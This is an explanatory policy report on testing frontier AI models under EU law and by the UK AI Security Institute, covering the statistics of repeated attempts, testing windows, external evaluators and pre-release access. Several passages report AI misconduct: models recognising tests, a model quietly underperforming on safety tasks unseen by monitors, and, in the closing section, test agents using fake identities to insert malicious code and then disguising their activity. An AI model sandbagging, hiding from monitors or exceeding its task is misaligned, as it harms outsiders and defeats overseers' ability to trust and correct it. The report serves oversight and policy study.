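A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 30 times out of 30 about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 9.5%. More generally, *n* failures in a row rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n*.

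Small success rates matter because an attacker can also try again. With a 5% chance per run, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Cheap models make this worse. According to The Decoder, a cyber range test of 100 million tokens costs AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 97% of the time.

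These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every attempt for the same reason. On a live network, failed attempts may alert the defenders, who can then block the attacker. Repetition helps most where an attacker can practise in private, for instance by searching for flaws in a copy of widely used software.

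Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government can easily afford. Time is a bigger problem, because the runs would take about 4,600 hours unless AISI could operate many copies of the range at once. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says allocates more runs to tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops early on the others. This saves runs, but testers would still typically need many of them to see a rare success.

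A single success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 78%, again by the 95% standard. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less, and Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### Short windows, recognised tests and later changes

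In early 2025, Ghanem was already describing short testing windows before release. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and it completed 12 runs only because some of them ran at the same time. In that time, a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could have completed about two typical runs back to back. OpenAI launched the model four days after the tests ended, which left little time to fix any serious problems they found.

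Tests with human participants are the hardest to fit into the short time before a release. The laboratory trial in biology ran from June to August, and its results came out the following year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A developer that waited for such a trial would fall behind its rivals, so release decisions have to rest on faster, less realistic tests or on trials of older models.

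Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would judge the test transcript more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or hold back its abilities. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some internal safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

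This problem casts more doubt on reassuring results, such as a low score on a test of ability or a clean record on a test of conduct, than on worrying ones. A model can't fake the ability to break into a network, so the Zero Energy result holds whether or not the models knew they were in a simulation.

Finally, customers may not get the same version of a model that testers saw. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it vets people who want fuller access to the model's cyber abilities. AISI's result therefore overstates what an ordinary customer can do, unless the customer finds a jailbreak.

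Changes can also make a model more dangerous. In AISI's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same product name, but anyone relying on the first test would have missed this result.

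## Who must test under EU law

EU law makes the company that develops a frontier model responsible for testing it. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The provider must document the evaluation and include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or do harm. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the wording of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, including risks from developing, selling or using the model.

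No authority has to approve the release. Model A's developer decides whether the test results are good enough, though the AI Office may later disagree and order changes or a withdrawal.

Article 55 sets no pass mark and no minimum number of tests. According to the Act's preamble, companies should evaluate a model in particular before first putting it on the market, and can test it internally or externally "as appropriate". The Code of Practice gives its signatories a much more detailed procedure, but companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, have little guidance beyond this.

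### From a list of risks to a decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the Code's four-step procedure. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Every provider's list of risks must include the four that testers usually start from: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could occur.

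For cyberattacks, Model A's developer might write a scenario in which a criminal gang with little expertise uses the model to shut down hospital networks. The developer then gathers information about past attacks and rival models, tests Model A, works out how the abilities it finds could lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and losses in euros, or just a word such as "moderate", which a regulator would find much harder to dispute.

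The developer compares the result with the risk tiers in its Framework. The tiers for the four listed risks must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also needs a safety margin, in case its tests missed an ability or someone later bypasses the safeguards. But it chooses the tiers and the size of the margin itself, and whether a model has reached a tier can depend on a single word in the tier's definition, such as "hardened".

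If Model A is too dangerous to release as it is, the developer can train it to refuse more requests, filter its answers or offer it only to vetted customers, and then assess the risks again with those safeguards in place. Under the Code, the developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A company that released a model after finding the risks unacceptable would clearly break its commitment, but it would be much harder to catch one that had persuaded itself the risks were acceptable.

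The Code requires the full procedure at least before release. During training and internal use, it requires lighter tests at points the provider chooses, such as after a certain amount of training compute or when more people get access. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months after only light testing, unless those tests or an incident gave it reason to do more.

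### Quality, time and access

Under the full procedure, tests must be accurate in their own setting, fairly indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by others. Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the provider's scenario could. If the gang in the hospital example would have ready-made hacking tools and a week of computing time, Model A's testers should give the model at least as much. They must also use methods that make the model less likely to hide its abilities.

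Under the Code, members of the testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, for which a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work is a suitable qualification. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and data on its internal activity. They also need enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can fix a broken tool before it makes the model look weaker than it is.

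The Code gives "at least 20 business days", including time to design and debug the tests, as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. That doesn't prove that OpenAI fell short of the Code, because the 20 days are not a minimum, AISI had already built its range, and OpenAI had other evidence. But if OpenAI had relied mainly on AISI's test to judge the cyber risk, it would have needed a good explanation for the short testing period.

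A provider must repeat the procedure whenever it has to update its Model Report, though it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that are still valid. If an outside development prompts the update, such as researchers publishing a better way to test for hacking ability, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete it. Model A's first six-monthly update would be due by 1 March 2027.

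### When a provider needs an external evaluator

A provider that follows the Code must run its own tests and also have qualified external evaluators test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The provider must give them the same sort of access, time and resources as its own team. While the Code was being drafted, industry objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected testers access under strict conditions.

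To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the provider in its finances, operations or management. A testing firm that earned 80% of its income from OpenAI would surely not qualify as independent for OpenAI's models. A firm that earned 10% might, but the Code sets no threshold.

The provider can do without external evaluators in two cases. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have gone through the full procedure or have reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

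- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On simple benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

These conditions work well for a cheap "mini" version of Model A that scores lower on everything. They are harder to apply when a benchmark is too easy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so a benchmark that counted only successes would rate them equal. But GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost well under half as much, which matters to an attacker. The third condition ought to prevent OpenAI from using the exemption for cyber risk here, because OpenAI knows about this difference, but a company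 that had measured only success rates would not know about it.

The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model could need external testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The new model can stay on sale in the meantime, unless the provider finds that the new model's risks have become unacceptable.

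The other case is a provider that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. For Model A's release on 1 September, 20 business days of testing would have to begin by 4 August, and a call before that would have to open by 7 July. This schedule leaves no time to sign contracts or think about the results, so a careful developer would start looking in the spring.

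If the search fails, the provider can release the model without external testing but must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the risks. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer a low fee or unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. It would have to justify the lack of external testing in the Model Report, but the AI Office would receive that report at release or later.

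The AI Office is working out which evaluators count as suitable. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Published scores would make it harder for a provider to reject a good evaluator or hire a friendly one. The Commission also links external evaluation to Article 55 itself, which suggests that providers outside the Code should expect to need it too.

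The Code's rules on external testing continue after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not take legal action against evaluators who follow its rules, or delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse. This gives evaluators a fairly strong right to publish, but only after customers have the model.

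### When the AI Office can test a model itself

Martino Lena notes that the AI Office has been able to run its own evaluations under Article 92 since 2 August 2026. The Act allows these evaluations for two purposes, and the Office must consult the AI Board before conducting any of them.

The Office can test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has requested from the provider is not enough. The Office would have a weak case for running its own cyber tests on Model A if the developer had answered a request with a thorough account of its tests, but a much better case if the developer had sent a two-page summary.

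The Office can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, even if it doesn't suspect the provider of breaking any rule. The Act mentions in particular testing after an alert from the scientific panel, which the panel can send when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

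AI Office staff can do the testing, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for the July workshop, treats these experts separately from the evaluators that providers hire, so scoring well as a provider's evaluator won't automatically qualify anyone to test for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute (2026) criticised the Commission's draft procedural rules, saying their independence criteria for experts were too narrow and weak. The criteria covered ties such as ownership, shared staff and contracts over the previous 12 months, so someone who had left a developer 13 months earlier could apparently have tested its models.

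The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The AI Office would need a version without safeguards to measure the model's abilities, and the phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover this. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that the Office can also get model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts them, but this is weak evidence because Mills confuses the rules for general-purpose models with those for high-risk systems. A provider that refuses a lawful request for access risks a fine.

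Article 92 allows the Office to test particular models but does not make testing routine. Stan describes it as a power to evaluate models before release. To use it that way, the Office would need to know about the model, have grounds to act and arrange access before the launch date. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act covers a company's research on unreleased models.

### The AI Office's capacity to test

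The AI Office has to build much of its testing capacity from scratch. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Office also has a post for a lead scientific adviser, whose role is to keep its evaluations scientifically sound.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the scientific panel now has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. Panel members can't work for AI providers or have contracts with them. This protects their independence but excludes many people with recent experience of testing frontier models. The Office also has a looser Network of Evaluators, drawn from research institutions, companies and public bodies. The network grew out of a December 2024 workshop that more than 70 organisations attended.

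Staff numbers are probably the tightest limit. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended higher pay and active headhunting like AISI's. They also wanted a team to follow developments at the frontier, which no one had the job of doing because staff were too busy with urgent deadlines. The evaluation unit had 36 people in August and could perhaps examine a few models closely each year at that size, while OpenAI alone released two this autumn.

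In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications these evaluators need, what they should be able to see, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their reports. It also suggests that the Office might grade the evaluators. Two companies have already begun to answer some of these questions themselves.

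### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The case for embedding evaluators is that the usual external tests come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model could also do damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and a tester can't check those just by sending prompts to a finished model.

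On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators can examine information the company can't publish and then share reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI followed with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

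| Evaluator | Team or length of stay | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
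| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch conduct such as deception | Independent findings for the company and the public |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will look for subversion during training, in evaluations and in internal use, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. This work could plausibly count as an external evaluation of loss-of-control risk under the Code if it covers the model that OpenAI later releases. The work described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* probably could not count on its own, because Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and a provider needs an external evaluation of the model itself.

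OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written before either programme began, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Visits of six weeks or four months can answer a specific question, but they leave gaps in which a company may train and start using a new model.

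Evaluators' right to publish is also limited in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn METR's opinion and how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but can't check the reasoning. At OpenAI, the evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

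The AI Office may not see everything, because a provider has to attach evaluators' reports to its Model Report only as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Office could still ask the provider for the underlying evidence if it knew what to ask for, and METR's list of redacted evidence would be a good place to start.

### Companies marking their own work

The main objection to the EU's approach is that companies test their own models. The provider writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, runs most of the tests, picks the external evaluators and decides whether to release a product it has spent heavily on. This can bias the results even if the provider is honest. A team with a launch date will check an alarming result for mistakes because it could delay the release, but has less reason to check whether a broken tool caused a test to find nothing. The gap between OpenAI's and AISI's results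 on GPT-6 Astra's conduct is consistent with this bias, though the two tests covered different situations.

Access is the weakest part of the usual argument that only the companies have the access, skill and time to test a new model properly. A company can grant access or a law can require it, and METR now has a good deal of it at Anthropic. The companies' advantage in skill is also smaller than it used to be. AISI built a network that took OpenAI's best models to solve, and several nonprofits have tested frontier models for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that the Anthropic arrangement also needs expert evaluators and repeatable tests.

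The strongest point in the reply is about time. A company can start testing during training, while an outside evaluator who arrives a week before launch can do little more than run existing tests. Evaluators already inside the company avoid much of this problem, but there are too few of them to cover every developer, and the AI Office is even less able to do so.

It is reasonable to let companies run most of the tests, but that doesn't mean they alone should decide which results are too dangerous. An authority could set that threshold months in advance, without access to the unreleased model. The AI Office could, for example, publish tiers for cyber and biological risk that providers could make stricter but not looser. Such tiers would go out of date, as the compute threshold has, and a badly chosen one could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But updating a handful of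 tiers would be far less work for the Office than testing every model.

The Code also tries to reduce the conflict of interest within each company by separating the people responsible for a risk from those who monitor it and those who check the whole process for the board. The European Commission's October report on these roles compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Separating the roles should help with careless mistakes, but everyone involved may still depend on the company for their salary and shares.

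Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators solve the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Applying equally strict rules to AI evaluators would disqualify a large share of the experts in this small field, at least for now, so disclosure may be the best available compromise on social ties.

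The embedded evaluators' lack of authority is harder to address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR can publish a critical report, and ending the arrangement afterwards would somewhat damage Anthropic's reputation. This gives METR influence only as long as Anthropic cares about the reaction.

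Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. If EU law gave those teams a right to stay, they would resemble bank supervisors much more than METR does. They would need experienced testers at several companies at once, mostly in California, and the AI Office doesn't yet have enough people for its work in Brussels.

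## Testing by agreement at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AISI has plenty of experienced testers but can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, which is roughly the opposite of the AI Office's problem.

AISI is a safety institute, meaning a public body that tests AI models, researches their risks and advises its government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states in its November report that "AISI is not a regulator". A regulator may do the same work, but it can also give orders. The AI Office can demand documents from Model A's developer and fine it for refusing, whereas AISI can only request them. If AISI thought Model A too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings, but it could not delay the launch.

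AISI's lack of powers probably helps it see unfinished models, because a company takes less of a risk in showing one to a tester that can't fine it. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, access that a regulator might have to fight for. But a company that dislikes the scrutiny can stop cooperating.

In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 10 other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

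### From a taskforce to an institute

AISI grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as its chair. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release, according to AISI's progress reports.

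The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The institute still studies whether models could evade human control, and it has since published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether they misinform voters.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government abolished that department in 2026. It has presumably moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, because the MPs who scrutinise that department have examined AISI's work. AISI's web pages still named the old department in late October. No act of Parliament created AISI, so ministers can rename, move or close it without changing the law.

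In mid-2026, AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government called AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how to get the best performance out of a model, but their past jobs raise a question about independence similar to the one about METR's staff.

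### How a test is arranged

AISI describes its agreements with companies only in outline. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, signed in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, that covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". These descriptions omit how much notice a company must give before a launch and whether it can object to publication, both of which greatly affect how independent the testing is.

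A company that agrees to a test gives AISI access to a late version of the model. In 2025, for example, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misconduct in simulated scenarios. For ability tests, the company can let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so this is one of the main things AISI gains from an agreement.

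AISI then reports to the company. It measures the model's abilities and recommends ways to reduce the risks, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies don't have to follow the recommendations. AISI also attacks the internal monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving models, so some of its advice concerns how a company runs its laboratory.

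The institute has run some tests jointly with its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models together and to share research and access to models. Later that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

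AISI's publication practice has varied. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years but presented aggregated results. Such results can show that safeguards are improving overall, but they are not much use to a customer choosing between two models. AISI's list of posts includes an evaluation of o1 in December 2024, then no evaluation of a named commercial model until November 2025, when it evaluated three Anthropic models.

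AISI has named models much more often in 2026. For example, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Outsiders can compare such results with the developer's own claims, but often only weeks after launch, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the tests have changed

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that AISI's pre-release tests have identified "dozens of vulnerabilities". The minister's answer in March referred to "a large number". These figures are not very informative without a definition of a vulnerability, because a prompt that works once and a method that defeats almost every safeguard could each count as one.

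The government says AISI helps companies fix flaws before their models are in wide use. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to fix a flaw that a cooperative tester has demonstrated. But the published figures give the number of flaws AISI found, not how many safeguards companies changed before release or how many of the flaws the companies would have found on their own.

AISI's influence is hard to measure. For example, OpenAI tightened safeguards before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's results may have contributed, but they came so close to the launch that OpenAI probably planned most of the changes earlier.

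Safeguards have improved in some areas. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards. If the earlier model took an expert 15 minutes, the later one would take 10 hours. That would deter many amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to AISI. AISI also reports that safeguards still vary between models.

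### Models that AISI did not see before release

In September 2026, AISI reportedly missed several important launches. The table shows what was reported about its access to some of that autumn's models.

| Model | Release | Tested by AISI before release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
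| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to miss AISI's pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, which probably explains why Mythos 5.1 missed the testing.

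*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that Politico's report was correct, so there is little doubt that the White House made the request. The evidence on individual models is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed that it withheld them.

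AISI can still test many models after release, but usually with the safeguards on unless the company helps. AISI couldn't even sign up as a customer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations.

### Whether AISI's access is secure

The September request showed that AISI can lose access even when a company is willing to cooperate. Almost all the companies it works with are American, and the US government can put more pressure on them than Britain can. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats an American export-control directive as a sign that access to frontier models is becoming a matter of national security. If so, an agreement between AISI and a company protects access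 only as long as the US government allows it.

American companies can also have their models tested by their own government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. A company that has gone through one government's tests may see less reason to go through another's, although Microsoft announced its partnership with AISI in the same month.

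There is also decent evidence that AISI's access has recovered. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Stronger evidence came in November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. That shows OpenAI was sharing models again, but not whether Anthropic was.

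Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But Kelly had already reported on 9 September that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, at least 32 days before the reversal. Even the longer gap is short by government standards, but companies launched several frontier models in that time.

The White House had asked only to test the models first, but testing periods are so short that whoever tests second might not start before launch. If an American review had delayed AISI's access to GPT-6.2 Astra by one more week, AISI would have started testing it on launch day.

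AISI's access therefore seems to be back but far from secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support private testing firms and research on verifying AI. Some of this work would be useful whatever happens in Washington. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. But none of this would replace testing an unreleased model with its filters off, which is why some MPs want to give AISI's access a legal basis.

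### When AISI finds a danger and the company releases anyway

If AISI tests a model and concludes that it is too dangerous to release, a developer that disagrees can still launch it the next day. The MPs' committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action if government and company safety assessments differ.

GPT-6 Astra came fairly close to this case. AISI tested the model before release and found more unsanctioned attacks than with earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI still released it. It is unclear how much of AISI's analysis OpenAI had seen by launch day, so the company may not have deliberately overridden a warning.

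OpenAI also had a reasonable defence, since AISI had tested the model without the cyber classifiers that customers would get. The same defence applies to AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can accept all of AISI's findings about a model's abilities and still believe its safeguards make the product safe enough to sell. AISI can test those safeguards too, but the developer decides whether they are good enough.

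AISI can put pressure on the developer mainly by embarrassing it. AISI could publish a warning about Model A, and ministers could ask the company to delay release. Customers, especially banks and public bodies, might hesitate to use the model. This pressure would work best on a company that sells to cautious customers and wants good relations with the British government. It would do little to stop a company that planned to publish Model A's weights.

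AISI also has a reason to be gentle, because it needs the company to share the next model. The limited evidence suggests that it can still criticise. It published its awkward findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and six weeks later it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so OpenAI evidently hadn't cut it off. This single example is weak evidence of how another company would react. Outsiders also can't see any criticism that AISI softened or kept private.

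### When the test itself causes trouble

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on so that they could download tools, and it had the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

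| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but failed. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

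Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The true difference between the models could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

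AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it admits that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved. It had good reason to, because on 21 July, four days before the trouble started, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

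The faulty instructions only partly explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. It was more critical of its own model in October, when it described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

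AISI published its own investigation on the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

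*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This makes the conduct hard to attribute to simple confusion, because a model that sincerely mistook the people for characters in an exercise should have stopped on learning that they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

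The incident is an argument for better containment, but a weak one against government testing in particular. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces those cases to a mistake in setting up a third party's test environment. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face during testing that month. Containment is difficult for government, company and private testers alike, because testing what an agent can do requires giving it some room to act.

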